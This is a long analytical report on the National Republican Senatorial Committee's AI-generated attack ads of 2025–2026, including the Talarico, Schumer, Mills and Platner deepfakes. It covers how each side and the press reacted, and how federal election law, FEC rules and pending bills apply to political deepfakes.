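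The NRSC could have called the remarks parody, as Shortsleeve's campaign did, and the whispering and the scream would support that. But parody works when the audience realises that the real person isn't speaking, which is difficult to reconcile with Rodriguez's argument that AI video lets voters see and hear the real thing. Healey's script is also easier to recognise as parody, because no governor would boast about driving out employers, whereas a politician fond of his old tweets might easily say "Oh this one is touching".

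Without those 30 words, the ad would have been a deep-not-so-fake in Elman's sense, much like Never Back Down's but with a label. The fake Talarico's tone and expression would still have been guesses, the ad would still have quoted only parts of the thread about the shootings, and the second voice would still have shortened "radicalized white men" to "white men". The NRSC could have fixed most of this by restoring the missing lines, dropping the echo, dating the tweets and enlarging the label. But the ad would still have shown a performance Talarico never gave or agreed to, unless the NRSC had done what Farid suggested for Schumer and put the words over a picture.

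## What other AI-generated ads has the NRSC made?

Between September 2025 and May 2026, the NRSC released at least eight other ads made partly or wholly with AI. Half of them attacked Democrats running for the Senate in Maine. The two most similar to the Talarico ad show realistic fakes of Chuck Schumer and Graham Platner delivering words the real politicians had said or written.

| Date | Ad | Target | Target's own words? | Likeness of the target | Label in the video |
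|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | AI music video | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Autumn 2025 | "Democrat's Favorite Shotgun Rider" | Roy Cooper, North Carolina | He has no lines | Unknown | Unknown |
| 14 October 2025 | "No Thanks, Janet" | Janet Mills, Maine | Two short lines, probably genuine | Probably real footage | Unknown |
| 17 October 2025 | Shutdown ad (30 seconds) | Chuck Schumer | Yes, from a print interview | Realistic | Small, bottom right |
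| December 2025 | "The Janet Mills Collection" | Janet Mills, Maine | No, the scenes are invented | Realistic | Unknown |
| 11 March 2026 | "Dramatic reading" of tweets (85 seconds) | James Talarico, Texas | About 83% of them | Realistic | Small and mostly faint, bottom right |
| By April 2026 | Video-game ad | Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan | Unknown | Video-game theme | Unknown |
| April 2026 | "Dramatic reading" of Reddit posts | Graham Platner, Maine | Yes, from old posts | Realistic | Bottom right |
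| May 2026 | Portable-toilet ad | Graham Platner, Maine | Unknown | A lookalike | Unknown |

The running times of the other seven ads are unknown.

### The first ads

NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, mentions the music video only in passing. More is known about the first ad against Janet Mills, the governor of Maine, which the NRSC released just before she entered the Democratic Senate primary. Townhall's *'No Thanks, Janet!' NRSC Comes Out Swinging Against Janet Mills* (2025) covered it on 14 October. A voice-over blames Mills for high prices, poor schools and new taxes, while five other speakers sarcastically thank her. The NRSC also launched a small website devoted to the same attack.

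The NRSC said that it had generated the ad "in part" with AI, but did not say which part. Mills's two lines in the transcript, "I'll never raise taxes" and "Welcome home", probably come from real recordings. Ramsey Touchberry, a congressional reporter at the Washington Examiner, wrote a few days later that the Schumer ad was the committee's first to use a fake video of an opponent. The sarcastic Mainers are more likely to be AI-generated.

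The Cooper ad seems to have used AI in much the same way. It mocks Roy Cooper, a former governor of North Carolina who was running for the Senate, as having lost touch with the state because chauffeurs have driven him around for so long. A waitress tells someone not to let him in, and his driver suggests trying "the other place". Cooper doesn't speak in the NRSC's transcript.

Both ads apparently used AI in place of actors and a film crew. A viewer might mistake the annoyed waitress for a real voter, but campaigns have hired actors for such parts for decades. The Schumer ad was a bigger step because it used AI to depict the opponent.

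### The Schumer ad

On 17 October 2025, in the third week of a government shutdown, the NRSC posted a 30-second ad about Schumer on X and YouTube. Schumer led the Senate Democrats, who were refusing to back a Republican funding bill without concessions on health care.

The quotation in the ad came from a 9 October article in Punchbowl News, a politics site. After saying "Every day gets better for us", Schumer explained that Democrats had long expected a fight over health care and had prepared for it. He said Republicans had planned to "threaten us, bamboozle us" until the Democrats gave in after a day or two.

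Schumer was describing his party's bargaining position, and "us" meant the Democrats. Republicans could fairly call the remark callous, since the shutdown was hurting people while he talked about political advantage. But the ad leaves out his explanation. It ends with the narrator claiming that the shutdown is making things worse across America and "Democrats love it", which goes well beyond what Schumer said.

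Punchbowl had published the remark only as text, NPR reported, so the NRSC had no clip and generated one. The fake Schumer stands in the halls of the Senate under harsh light. He says the remark twice, according to The Daily Beast, and then the camera moves in on his face. Mediaite's *Senate Republicans Shredded for Posting Bizarre AI-Generated Video of Schumer* quotes the narrator as saying that Schumer thinks playing with people's livelihoods "is just a game".

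Looping a quotation is an old editing trick that doesn't need AI. Here it makes one remark from an interview sound like a slogan. The grin at the end is harder to defend, partly because the fake Schumer smiles during the narrator's last sentence and so appears to enjoy the harm the narrator is describing.

Newsday reported that the ad also contains real footage, including service members queuing at a food bank. Mixing real and fake footage probably makes the fake footage more believable. The ad's label, in small, transparent type beside the NRSC's logo, was the same "AI GENERATED" that the committee later used for Talarico. YouTube also carried a separate notice.

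The NRSC posted the ad in the morning, and by that afternoon it had almost 500,000 views on X, according to NOTUS, while the committee's earlier AI ads had received only a few thousand.

The deepfake was probably a large part of the reason, but Schumer was also much better known than most Senate candidates, and the shutdown was the main story in Washington. Critics also helped spread the ad. Jon Levine, a reporter at the conservative Washington Free Beacon, pointed out the label but wrote that "we are at the doorstep of a terrifying new world". Touchberry called the ad a "slippery slope". Some viewers may have been appalled by the ad, and some may have had no Senate race to vote in. Schumer's seat was not up until 2028.

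Joanna Rodriguez answered the critics on X by writing, "Adapt & win or pearl clutch & lose." She told the Associated Press that campaigns would use AI-generated content and that its use would be "up to legal and ethical parameters". The committee has not specified its ethical parameters. The anonymous source who defended the Talarico ad five months later used almost the same phrase as Rodriguez did with the Associated Press.

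A Schumer line appeared again at the end of October, in a Halloween-themed ad about Mills. According to the NRSC's transcript, he says, "It gets better for us." The press release doesn't mention AI, but if the line came from the Punchbowl interview, there was no public recording of it. The NRSC may have used a clip from its own deepfake, hired an impressionist or found similar words in a real speech. If it reused the deepfake, the release gave recipients no notice that the voice was synthetic. The NRSC also released a Halloween shutdown ad about three Democrats running in Michigan.

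### An invented scene in Maine

In December 2025 the NRSC targeted Mills again with "The Janet Mills Collection", a mock infomercial that imitates 1990s television shopping ads. TechStory describes a mechanical-sounding narrator introducing a series of realistic-looking scenes. In one, an AI-generated Mills gives a boy "a no-parent-permission-required estrogen kit", according to LGBTQ Nation's *Republicans make deepfake AI video of Democrat*.

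Voters can argue about the NRSC's charges against Mills, but she never handed a child a hormone kit. The actual dispute was over policy. Mills had refused to give in to pressure from President Trump to bar transgender pupils from school sports. The NRSC accused her of supporting transgender treatments for minors in order to enrich her family, because her sister was an executive at a health system that provides them.

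Rodriguez had defended the Schumer ad two months earlier by saying that the words were Schumer's own. That defence doesn't work for this ad, because the NRSC made up the whole scene. It would be easier to defend as satire, since the product's name is plainly a joke and the shopping-channel format shows that the ad isn't meant literally. I expect it to fool fewer people than the Talarico ad.

But a screenshot or a few seconds of the video would lose most of that protection, leaving a realistic picture of a governor giving drugs to a child.

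### Graham Platner reads his Reddit posts

Of the NRSC's later ads, the one most like the Talarico ad came out in April 2026 and targeted Graham Platner, who was competing with Mills for the Democratic nomination to face Republican Senator Susan Collins. Platner had written controversial posts on Reddit 10 to 15 years earlier. In the ad, an AI-generated Platner sits shirtless and hunched over a laptop, typing constantly, while a voice much like his reads some of the posts aloud.

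*Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) noted the similarity to the Talarico video. The NRSC again called the performance a "dramatic reading" at the beginning and end and put the AI label in the lower right corner. It is unknown whether the NRSC added invented remarks between the posts, as it did for Talarico.

The fake Talarico appears as a candidate in a blazer, looking back fondly on his tweets, while the fake Platner sits at a keyboard, so viewers could take the scene as a re-enactment of the day he wrote the posts. The Platner ad is arguably fairer about when he held these views, but it is less fair in how it portrays him, because the NRSC chose to show him bare-chested and typing frantically, and both details make him look unhinged.

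Platner had also distanced himself from his posts much more clearly than Talarico had. He said he regretted them, had written them to provoke people, and had "transformed over time". A viewer who takes the video for a recent recording would think he still stands by them.

Platner responded that he was not surprised Republicans were using AI against Democrats. He predicted that people would abuse it and that it would be "weaponized in political campaigns" (Bangor Daily News, 2026). Ron Schmidt, a political scientist at the University of Southern Maine, thought viewers might mistake the video and audio for real. He acknowledged that the ad is labelled a dramatisation, but said this "isn't necessarily the message people will take away".

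Collins's campaign said the ad was not its own, so she could benefit from the attack without having to defend it. The campaign added that she believed AI-generated ads should be clearly labeled and "should not be materially deceptive", but it did not say whether the NRSC's ad met that standard.

Mills had signed a law the previous month requiring political ads in Maine to disclose deepfakes. The law had not yet taken effect, and the state's ethics commission still had to write the rules. The Platner ad already carried a label, so a disclosure requirement alone might not have changed it much.

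### The other 2026 ads

By April the NRSC had made more than half a dozen AI ads against Democrats, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*. One was a video-game-themed ad about the Democratic Senate candidates in Michigan. The theme makes it obvious that the events on screen aren't real, so the ad is closer to a political cartoon than to the Talarico video.

In late May the committee attacked Platner again over his crude Reddit posts about portable toilets. The New York Post's *Republicans needle Graham Platner with devastating AI porta potty ad* (2026) describes a man who looks like Platner going into a portable toilet and a child coming out of the one next to it. The NRSC had moved from reading his posts aloud to acting out a scene based on them, with the child included to make viewers more disgusted.

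Platner won the nomination but left the race after he was accused of rape, and Democrats chose Troy Jackson to replace him, according to The New York Sun. The November result in Maine is therefore weak evidence of whether the AI ads against Platner worked.

It is unclear whether the NRSC released more AI ads before the election. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) surveyed AI attack ads in October, and its Senate examples came from super PACs and Ken Paxton's campaign. The NRSC may have left this kind of ad to its allies by then, or its later ones may have drawn less notice. *Republicans defend AI drag queen attack ad amid backlash* (Edwards, 2026) covered an October ad of a North Carolina Democrat dancing with a drag performer, but the NRCC, the Republican committee for House races, made that one.

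### From Schumer to Talarico

The fake Schumer speaks only 12 words, six words said twice, if The Daily Beast's count is right. The fake Talarico speaks 173 words and is on screen for more than a minute. Dale took this as a sign of how quickly the technology had advanced.

Better software probably accounts for part of the difference. A long performance is harder to fake than a single sentence because viewers have more time to notice a face that changes shape or a voice that drifts. But the NRSC could have joined several short clips together, using the breaks between the five tweets as natural places to cut. It is hard to say how much of the difference was technical without knowing the software or seeing the unedited output.

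The NRSC also gave the fake Talarico a larger role than the fake Schumer. In the Schumer ad, the narrator makes the accusations, including that Democrats "love" the shutdown, and the fake Schumer supplies a quotation and a smile. In the Talarico ad, the narrator only introduces and closes the reading, and the fake Talarico delivers the NRSC's commentary himself, saying "Oh I love this one too!"

Viewers who believed the Schumer footage was real could still recognise the narrator's claims as Republican opinion, but those who believed the Talarico footage had no similar way to tell that the remarks in it were invented.

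### Why the committee uses AI

An NRSC spokesperson told Axios that the committee used AI to create ads, analyse data and find new small donors. Republicans also told Axios that AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than traditional commercials. That helps explain the Cooper ad, which would otherwise have needed a diner, a car and several actors. It explains the deepfakes of Schumer and Talarico much less well, because showing a quotation on screen as text costs almost nothing.

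Speed is not a full explanation either. The NRSC released the Schumer ad eight days after the Punchbowl article and the Talarico ad eight days after the Texas primary. An ordinary production team could have made an attack ad in that time, though perhaps not one that showed the opponent speaking.

The more convincing reason is that AI ads attract attention. The source familiar with the NRSC's thinking told Dale that AI was a "consistently effective" way to highlight opponents' statements. Dale wrote that the committee saw little downside, because outrage and news coverage bring more attention to an ad and its message.

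The viewing figures from October 2025 support only part of this. The music video and the first Mills ad got only a few thousand views, so using AI was not enough to attract an audience. People watched a realistic fake of a famous opponent during a national crisis, and the same trick may attract less notice once they have seen it several times. The committee has not published evidence that any of the ads changed votes, though "effective" could also refer to donations or press coverage.

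Some political operatives were less confident and warned Axios that voters might dismiss such ads as "AI slop" or decide that the people behind them were dishonest. An angry news story can give a committee the attention it wants, but the committee would have a harder time if voters stopped believing its other ads.

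## How did Democrats, watchdogs, Republicans and voters react?

Democrats and a liberal watchdog condemned the ad within two days. The NRSC defended it, and no Republican is known to have criticised it publicly. There is very little evidence of what ordinary voters thought.

### The Talarico campaign

Talarico's campaign answered with a stock sentence that it adjusted as the story grew. In the first version, which the Washington Examiner printed on 11 March, JT Ennis complained of "stale attacks" and did not mention AI. In the version in Dale's CNN article of 13 March, the campaign instead said its opponents were spending their time "making deepfake AI videos to mislead Texans". The rest of the sentence, about uniting the people of Texas to win in November, was the same. Reuters printed nearly the same line on 28 March.

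Ennis objected to the deepfake only in the second version. He did not point out in either version that the NRSC had made up six of the remarks, which was probably his strongest complaint. He also did not call for a new law, though Talarico had helped write one on sexually explicit deepfakes the year before.

Ennis also blamed the wrong people. According to Dale, "they" meant the candidates in the Republican primary, but the NRSC made the ad. Paxton in particular is unlikely to have been involved, because the NRSC was backing Cornyn against him.

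Talarico's campaign declined to give The Texas Tribune an interview or answer its questions for a 12 March article about his old statements. It referred the paper to his victory speech, in which he predicted that powerful people would "throw everything they have at us". The campaign has not explained its approach, but it may have thought that any argument about the video would turn into an argument about the tweets.

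### Calls for new laws

Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, responded on X on 12 March. He called such deepfakes "dangerous and wrong" and asked for protections "not just for politics, but for all Americans that could be targeted". He did not name a bill in the post.

Robert Weissman, co-president of Public Citizen, called the ad "a disgrace" in a statement the day the NRSC posted it. He argued that political deepfakes threaten democracy because voters have "no realistic way" to tell that they are watching a fake. A label could solve that problem if people saw it, but Weissman thought this one was so faint that it was "sort of like an admission of wrongdoing, more than an effort at transparency", according to Public Citizen.

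His point about the label is partly a guess about the NRSC's motive. The committee had put a similar small label on the Schumer ad, so it may have reused the design. But if it labels a video because viewers might otherwise be fooled, it has little excuse for making the label hard to read.

Weissman's "no realistic way" is probably too strong. Some viewers will have spotted the label or wondered why a candidate's speech ended in a scream. Political operatives told Axios in April that most voters can now tell what is real. Neither they nor Weissman offered evidence, and even Farid missed the label at first.

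Common Dreams, a progressive news site, set out what Public Citizen wanted from the federal government:

- The FEC should treat deceptive political uses of AI as fraudulent misrepresentation, the existing federal offence of falsely claiming to speak or act for another candidate or party.
- Congress should ban deceptive uses of AI in political messages and require prominent labels on AI-generated content.

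With no federal rule in place, Public Citizen was also working with state legislators. The labelling requirement would have forced the NRSC to make its label's text bigger. It is less clear whether the ban would have covered the Talarico ad if it had carried a large label, because that depends on whether viewers who know a video is fake can still be deceived by it.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Dale that "once one campaign demonstrates a tactic, others adopt it" for fear of falling behind, and she expected synthetic media to become routine in both parties. If she is right, public criticism alone won't stop the practice. Daniel Schiff, a Purdue University professor who has studied thousands of deepfakes, was more openly critical. He told Reuters that it was "harmful for politicians and campaigns to continue normalising this".

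### Would authenticity have been a better answer?

The following week, Max Flugrath proposed in The Bulwark that Democrats worry less about rebutting such ads and show voters the real candidate. Flugrath, who works for the voting rights group Fair Fight Action, drew on Drew Westen's 2007 book *The Political Brain*, which argues that voters respond to emotional tone and nonverbal cues before they consider policy. On that theory, a fact-check comes too late, and a candidate does better to respond by showing voters his own character.

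Flugrath thought Talarico was well placed to do this because he had a strong social media team and plenty of footage of himself at town halls and in hearings, and had gone on Fox News. Flugrath urged him to own the tweets, arguing that the NRSC had broken a basic rule: "never help your opponent tell a strong moral story in their own words".

The advice is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Flugrath's best example is a post in which Talarico shared a Republican attack with the comment "I approve this message". Flugrath wrote that it outperformed the Republicans' post sixfold, but didn't say by what measure. The attack, described in AlterNet's *GOP attack on Texas Democrat collapses*, used genuine footage of Talarico telling a Texas congregation that "Christ is the immigrant deported without due process". The exchange was on 10 March, the day before the deepfake came out.

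Talarico could approve that message because he had delivered it. Posting the same reply to the deepfake would have meant approving its invented remarks too, including the one about how he should have been a preacher. He could have approved the tweets and disowned the rest, but that reply would have been closer to a fact-check and much less catchy.

Flugrath also cited an NBC News poll, taken a week after the Schumer deepfake, in which 52% of voters blamed Trump and congressional Republicans for the shutdown and 42% blamed Democrats. The poll shows that the ad didn't win the argument for Republicans, but not that it had no effect, because nobody knows what the figures would have been without it and many respondents had presumably never seen it.

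His remaining example was Nikki Fried, the only Democrat to win statewide in Florida in 2018. He had worked on her campaign for agriculture commissioner and credited her win to her focus on practical problems. He may be right, but we can't learn from her race how to answer a deepfake.

Another problem with telling Talarico to double down is that he had already said he would probably have worded the posts differently. An authentic answer would have included that reservation.

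Flugrath's approach also depends on voters seeing both videos. People who followed Talarico could compare the fake with hours of real footage of him. But a statewide candidate has to reach many people who know nothing about him, and those who saw only the ad would have no real footage to compare it with.

### The NRSC and other Republicans

Joanna Rodriguez replied to Dale that Democrats were "panicking" over Talarico's own words. That remained the NRSC's public position, and she told Reuters much the same thing two weeks later.

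Each side said the other was afraid. Ennis said Republicans were "scared of James Talarico", and Matt Angle, a Democratic strategist in Texas, told The Texas Tribune that the Republican attacks on Talarico were "more panicky than we've seen in the past". Angle thought Republicans wanted a culture war so that the election would not be about wages or the cost of insurance and utilities.

Rodriguez had some reason to think the tweets were awkward for Democrats, since the campaign would not answer the Tribune's questions about them. But Kim and Weissman objected to the fake video, and Rodriguez avoided that objection by calling their reaction panic about Talarico's words.

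Conservatives had been more willing to criticise the Schumer ad. Besides the journalists who objected when it came out, Dean Karayanis, a former producer for the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh, wrote a wary column about it in The Washington Times (2025). He thought the AI video had far more impact than a reading of the quote would have, and that AI allowed for "even more deceptive" ads. He did not call for a ban. Courts had rejected attempts to regulate manipulated ads, and he concluded that political deepfakes were "here to stay now that Senate Republicans have broken the taboo".

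Perhaps that is why the Talarico ad met less resistance on the right. The taboo had gone, and Talarico was a Democrat whom Republicans badly wanted to beat. The closest thing to Republican criticism that spring came from the unnamed operatives who warned Axios about a backlash to such ads in general.

### How the press described the ad

News outlets across the political spectrum called the video a deepfake, including the conservative outlet that the NRSC had given the exclusive. They differed more on whether they told readers about the invented remarks.

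| Outlet | Date in March 2026 | Description of the ad | Did it identify the added remarks as invented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Examiner | 11 | A "deepfake attack ad" that uses Talarico's words against him | No |
| Common Dreams | 12 | An "AI deepfake" based on real posts | Yes |
| The Texas Tribune | 12 | A "pseudo Talarico" reading his old posts | No |
| CNN (Dale) | 13 | A "real-looking but fake version" of the candidate | Yes |
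| The Bulwark | Following week | A "high-quality deepfake" and a "psyop" | No |
| Reuters | 28 | A "deepfake" in which he recites old posts | No |

Reuters quoted one of the remarks, "So true. So true", without saying that Talarico had not written it, and then described the fake Talarico as reciting posts he had written years ago. A reader could easily conclude that he had written the remark too. The omission helped the NRSC, whose whole defence was that the words were his.

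Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, attributed the ad to "Texas Republicans", although a national committee had made it.

Reuters also included the ad in a wider story about misinformation. That word fits the invented remarks and the impression that Talarico had recorded the video. It fits the tweets less well, since he wrote them, though the NRSC had cut the opening of one.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an online monitor of harm caused by AI. Its entry *AI Deepfakes Used to Mislead Voters in 2026 US Midterm Campaigns* names the NRSC and classes the episode as an "AI Incident", the monitor's term for a case in which harm has already happened.

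AI wrote the entry's summary and explanation, and the OECD warns that the monitor does not represent its views, so the entry is not an official finding, though it sounds like one. It also makes a stronger claim than Schiff, who had told Reuters that such content "risks" further eroding trust in institutions. The entry treats the erosion of voter trust as a fact. It records how the news coverage was classified and adds no evidence of harm.

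### What is known about voters

There is no known poll about the ad, and no published interview with a Texas voter who had seen it. It is also unknown how many people watched it, how X users replied to the NRSC's post, or whether they attached a Community Note, which X uses to add context to misleading posts.

The remaining evidence of how voters reacted is anecdotal. In a small online discussion of the CNN story, most commenters were hostile to Republicans. One thought Talarico should stand by "God is non-binary", and another hoped the coverage would help him as the row over his Colbert interview had. The commenters may not have been Texans, and they had come across an article about a deepfake, so their comments don't show how someone would react to the video without being warned.

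The Texas Tribune reported that a voter in Governor Abbott's audience at a campaign event in Manor shouted that Talarico was "the Antichrist". This happened on 10 March, before the ad came out, so it was not a reaction to the ad.

### Did the criticism spread the ad?

Dale's point that outrage brings a deepfake more attention is plausible, and the Schumer ad offers some support for it. The ad had almost 500,000 views on X by the afternoon of its release and more than 1.8 million by 5 November, less than three weeks later. So over 70% of those views came later, while news outlets were reporting on the ad and critics were sharing it. But the shutdown was still going on, and X may have kept recommending the video anyway. Early sharing was modest, with 364 reposts when Gizmodo published its article.

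Talarico's interview with Colbert is a better example of controversy attracting viewers. AlterNet reported that the interview, which CBS did not air, got more than 9 million views on YouTube, and that many commenters said they had watched only because of the dispute. His campaign raised over $2.5 million within 24 hours. That attention went to Talarico himself, whereas a loud campaign to have the NRSC's video taken down might have sent people to the deepfake.

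News outlets could repeat the tweets without repeating the deception. Common Dreams spread the NRSC's attack further by quoting from four of the five posts, but it also told readers that the video was fake and that the remark about white men followed a series of mass shootings. The Texas Tribune supplied even more of the missing context. The Examiner's exclusive was much better publicity for the NRSC because it quoted three of the tweets and the "open borders" charge with no such context.

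Much of the coverage also reached people who had no vote in Texas. A newspaper in Pakistan reprinted the Reuters story.

The Republican attack on Talarico's old statements did not depend on the ad, since some of the statements already circulating were not in it. Representative Brandon Gill and Stephen Miller, the White House deputy chief of staff, both mocked Talarico for saying there are six biological sexes, a remark he made while asking how a bill would affect intersex children. The ad probably brought more attention to a few of his posts, but nobody can say how much.

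*The Era of Deepfakes Is Giving Democrats Heartache* (Egan and Stein, 2026) described the choice candidates face in June, after a super PAC had released another AI ad about Talarico. They can respond and give the ad attention, or ignore it and risk that voters believe it. They can also respond while repeating little of the ad. Weissman's statement criticised the deepfake without quoting any tweets, and Ennis could have added that Talarico never said "So true, so true" without repeating the line about white men.

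## Did federal law or platform rules restrict the ad?

No federal law stopped the NRSC from releasing the ad or required it to tell viewers that the video was AI-generated. The closest provision, 52 U.S.C. 30124, bans fraudulently posing as another candidate's representative. It almost certainly does not cover a party committee's attack ad with the committee's own logo in the corner. The FEC, which enforces the ban, also had too few members in March 2026 to rule on the matter. Social media companies had their own rules, but there is no sign that any of them removed the ad.

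### Posing as an opponent

*Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021), a section of the U.S. Code, prohibits certain lies about whom a person speaks for. The offence is usually called fraudulent misrepresentation. The first part bars candidates for federal office, and their employees and agents, from fraudulently presenting themselves or a committee they control as speaking or acting for another candidate or party "on a matter which is damaging" to that candidate or party. The second part bars anyone from posing as a candidate's or party's representative to raise money.

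The NRSC is not a candidate, so the first part could apply only if the committee had acted as a candidate's agent. It was backing Cornyn, but there is no evidence that his campaign requested or approved the ad.

The ad was damaging in the legal sense, as nearly all attack ads are. The FEC takes "damaging" to mean intended to suppress votes for the person misrepresented, as its Republican chairman, Sean Cooksey, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey on Notification of Disposition* in September 2024.

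It is harder to say whether the NRSC presented itself as speaking for Talarico. A viewer who missed the label would think he was talking. But the NRSC's logo appeared in the corner of the ad, and a candidate's own video would not usually carry the logo of a committee that opposes him.

Fraud also requires an intent to deceive. The NRSC labelled the video and announced its use of AI in a press release. Talarico's lawyers could point out that the label was faint, but that is weak evidence of fraud given the press release.

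The fundraising ban does cover party committees, but the ad's transcript contains no request for money. If the fake Talarico had asked viewers to donate, the NRSC would have faced much more legal risk. In 2010 a federal court in Texas ruled against the founder of a "Republican Victory Committee" who raised nearly $50,000 by passing it off as an official arm of the party. But FEC commissioners do not always agree on what the ban covers, and in *MUR #6802* they split 2–2 over whether the NRCC, the Republican committee for House races, had broken it.

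### The congressman's postcard

The nearest precedent is a postcard that the NRCC mailed to Idaho voters in October 1992. The front showed a white limousine outside the Capitol. The message on the back, addressed "Dear Supporter", thanked voters for sending the writer to Washington and cheerfully described how he was spending their taxes. It ended with the name of Larry LaRocco, the Democratic congressman, in large, bold print. LaRocco had not written it, and his campaign complained to the FEC about "a fabrication and forgery".

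Like the Talarico ad, the postcard combined a politician's record with remarks he never made. LaRocco did not dispute the figures in it. The NRCC's name appeared in the return address, the postage mark, and a disclaimer it printed upside down in tiny type.

In July 1993 the commissioners voted 6–0 that there was no reason to believe the NRCC or LaRocco's Republican opponent had committed fraudulent misrepresentation. The FEC reasoned that the Republicans seemed to want readers to know who had sent the card, because they had named themselves. The commissioners also voted 4–2 that the upside-down disclaimer was not clear enough, but they only sent a letter of admonishment.

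The NRSC could rely heavily on that decision. Its position is arguably safer, because the Republican candidate in Idaho had authorised the postcard and no candidate is known to have authorised the Talarico ad. But the comparison is weaker because the ad was more realistic. Few voters would believe that a congressman had written to them about lunch with his favourite lobbyist, whereas a politician might well record himself reading his old tweets. The postcard's return address was also easier to find than a small logo in a video.

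Small print does not always protect a sponsor. Cooksey described a letter that a Republican campaign sent on the letterhead of the Orange County Democrats during a 2000 House race in California. The only sign of the real sender was in very small print on the back flap of the envelope, and the FEC found reason to believe the campaign had broken the law. The NRSC, by contrast, put its own logo on the video.

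### The petition for a new rule

Public Citizen, which later condemned the Talarico ad, asked the FEC in 2023 to apply the ban to deepfakes. The commissioners deadlocked that June over whether to invite comments on the group's first petition, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Campaign Finance Policy* (2024). Public Citizen petitioned again in July, and in August the commissioners voted unanimously to invite public comments. They received more than 2,000, including a joint comment from 52 members of Congress who supported a rule.

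The second petition asked the FEC to state that the ban applies when candidates or their agents misrepresent an opponent through deliberately false AI-generated content, unless they clearly and conspicuously disclose it. Even that rule might not have covered the Talarico ad. Public Citizen accepted that the rule would not stop abuses by outside groups, because the statute covers only candidates and their agents. The NRSC would also have had to argue that its label was conspicuous, and it would probably have lost that argument.

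On 19 September 2024 the FEC voted not to make a new rule on AI and chose to apply existing law case by case, according to its *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024). It also issued an interpretive rule, *Fraudulent Misrepresentation of Campaign Authority* (2024), which describes the statute as "technology neutral", so a campaign can commit the offence with a deepfake just as it can with a forged signature. But the campaign must still fraudulently present itself as acting for someone else. The interpretive rule binds neither the FEC nor the public.

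Public Citizen wanted the FEC to treat a deepfake of an opponent saying something he never said as fraudulent misrepresentation. Cooksey thought this went "well beyond the statute's terms". He wrote that a campaign that invents an opponent's statements generally complies with the law if a proper disclaimer shows who is responsible. He considered such a deepfake closer to defamation, which is a matter for state courts. The Republican National Committee had likewise told the FEC that the statute did not ban false representations "writ large".

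Cooksey's reading fits the wording better, since the statute refers to people who misrepresent themselves, and the few courts that have applied it have read it narrowly. But Public Citizen's view is plausible. The FEC's own example of a violation is a candidate who sends out letters containing damaging statements and fraudulently attributes them to an opponent. A realistic deepfake that doesn't name its sponsor would do much the same thing on video. Videos like the NRSC's are harder to judge because they name the sponsor, but many viewers won't look for the name.

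Two Democratic commissioners who supported the interpretive rule called it "a small piece of the puzzle" and hoped Congress would pass something broader (Lindenbaum and Broussard, 2024, *Statement of Commissioners Dara Lindenbaum and Shana M. Broussard on Interpretive Rule*).

### A regulator without a quorum

By March 2026, Lindenbaum and Broussard were the only commissioners left on the FEC, which has six seats and needs four members to hold meetings, issue advisory opinions or approve enforcement. The commission had lacked a quorum since 1 May 2025, according to its *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026), a court filing. President Trump had announced two nominees a month before the ad came out, but the Senate had not acted on them.

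The Senate took most of the year to confirm new commissioners to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). A committee advanced the nominees, Republicans Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote at the start of December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). On the morning of 7 December, the FEC still had no quorum, and the full Senate was expected to confirm both nominees that evening (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

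So the NRSC could not have obtained an official opinion on the ad beforehand, and Talarico could not have obtained a ruling before the election. This probably made little difference to the ad, because the statute fit it poorly. It may have mattered more to campaigns wondering how much they could get away with.

There is no public record of a complaint about the ad, but the FEC keeps open complaints confidential, so one could be in its backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters. The FEC would have five years, until March 2031, to seek civil penalties. However, any action requires four votes, and only four commissioners are in office, two Democrats and two Republicans, so a single commissioner could block it.

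### "Paid for by" and the broadcast rules

Federal law requires many political ads to name their sponsor. That requirement appears to cover AI-generated ads, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the sponsor doesn't have to disclose the use of AI. A campaign can therefore comply by adding a "paid for by" notice to a video, even if most viewers think the video is real.

The NRSC may not have needed even that notice, because the FEC's rules exempt some unpaid material on the internet. Campaign Legal Center (2020), a watchdog group suing the FEC over the exemption's scope, argued that it was narrow. The exemption might cover a free post on the NRSC's own account, but a version that the NRSC paid a platform to show would be harder to exempt. The NRSC has not said whether it paid to place the ad.

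In July 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, proposed that broadcasters announce on air when a political ad contains AI-generated content and record this in their files. The proposal covered companies that transmit ads, mainly radio and television stations, so even a final rule would not have applied to a post on X.

In February 2024, the FCC declared that robocalls with AI-generated voices are illegal unless the person called has agreed to them. The NRSC could post its deepfake of Talarico online, but it could not legally have used the same voice to read the same tweets in robocalls to people who had not agreed to them.

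### Bills in Congress

The main federal proposal is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (Congress, *S. 1213*, 2025), sponsored by Senators Amy Klobuchar, Josh Hawley, Chris Coons, Susan Collins and Michael Bennet. Hawley and Collins are Republicans, and the NRSC made its deepfake of Graham Platner to help Collins. Her campaign said AI ads "should not be materially deceptive," which echoed the bill's language.

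The table compares this bill with three from the previous Congress, all of which expired without becoming law.

| Bill | What it would do | Likely effect on the Talarico ad |
|---|---|---|
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act (S. 1213, 2025) | Ban the knowing distribution of materially deceptive AI-generated media about federal candidates | Possibly illegal, despite the real quotes |
| S. 3875 (2024) | Require disclaimers on certain AI-generated political ads | Legal with an adequate label |
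| REAL Political Advertisements Act (S. 1596, 2023) | Have the FEC define AI-generated content and develop disclaimer rules | Legal with a label that met the FEC's rules |
| Candidate Voice Fraud Prohibition Act (H.R. 4611, 2023) | Ban materially deceptive AI imitations of a candidate's voice, under certain conditions | Possibly illegal, unless the FEC's rules treated it as clear satire |

S. 1213 would close the biggest gap in the existing law because it is not limited to candidates and their agents. It also has a different test, which PolicySoup's summary of the bill, *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act*, describes as a "reasonable person" standard based on whether the media would create a "fundamentally different impression" from the real thing.
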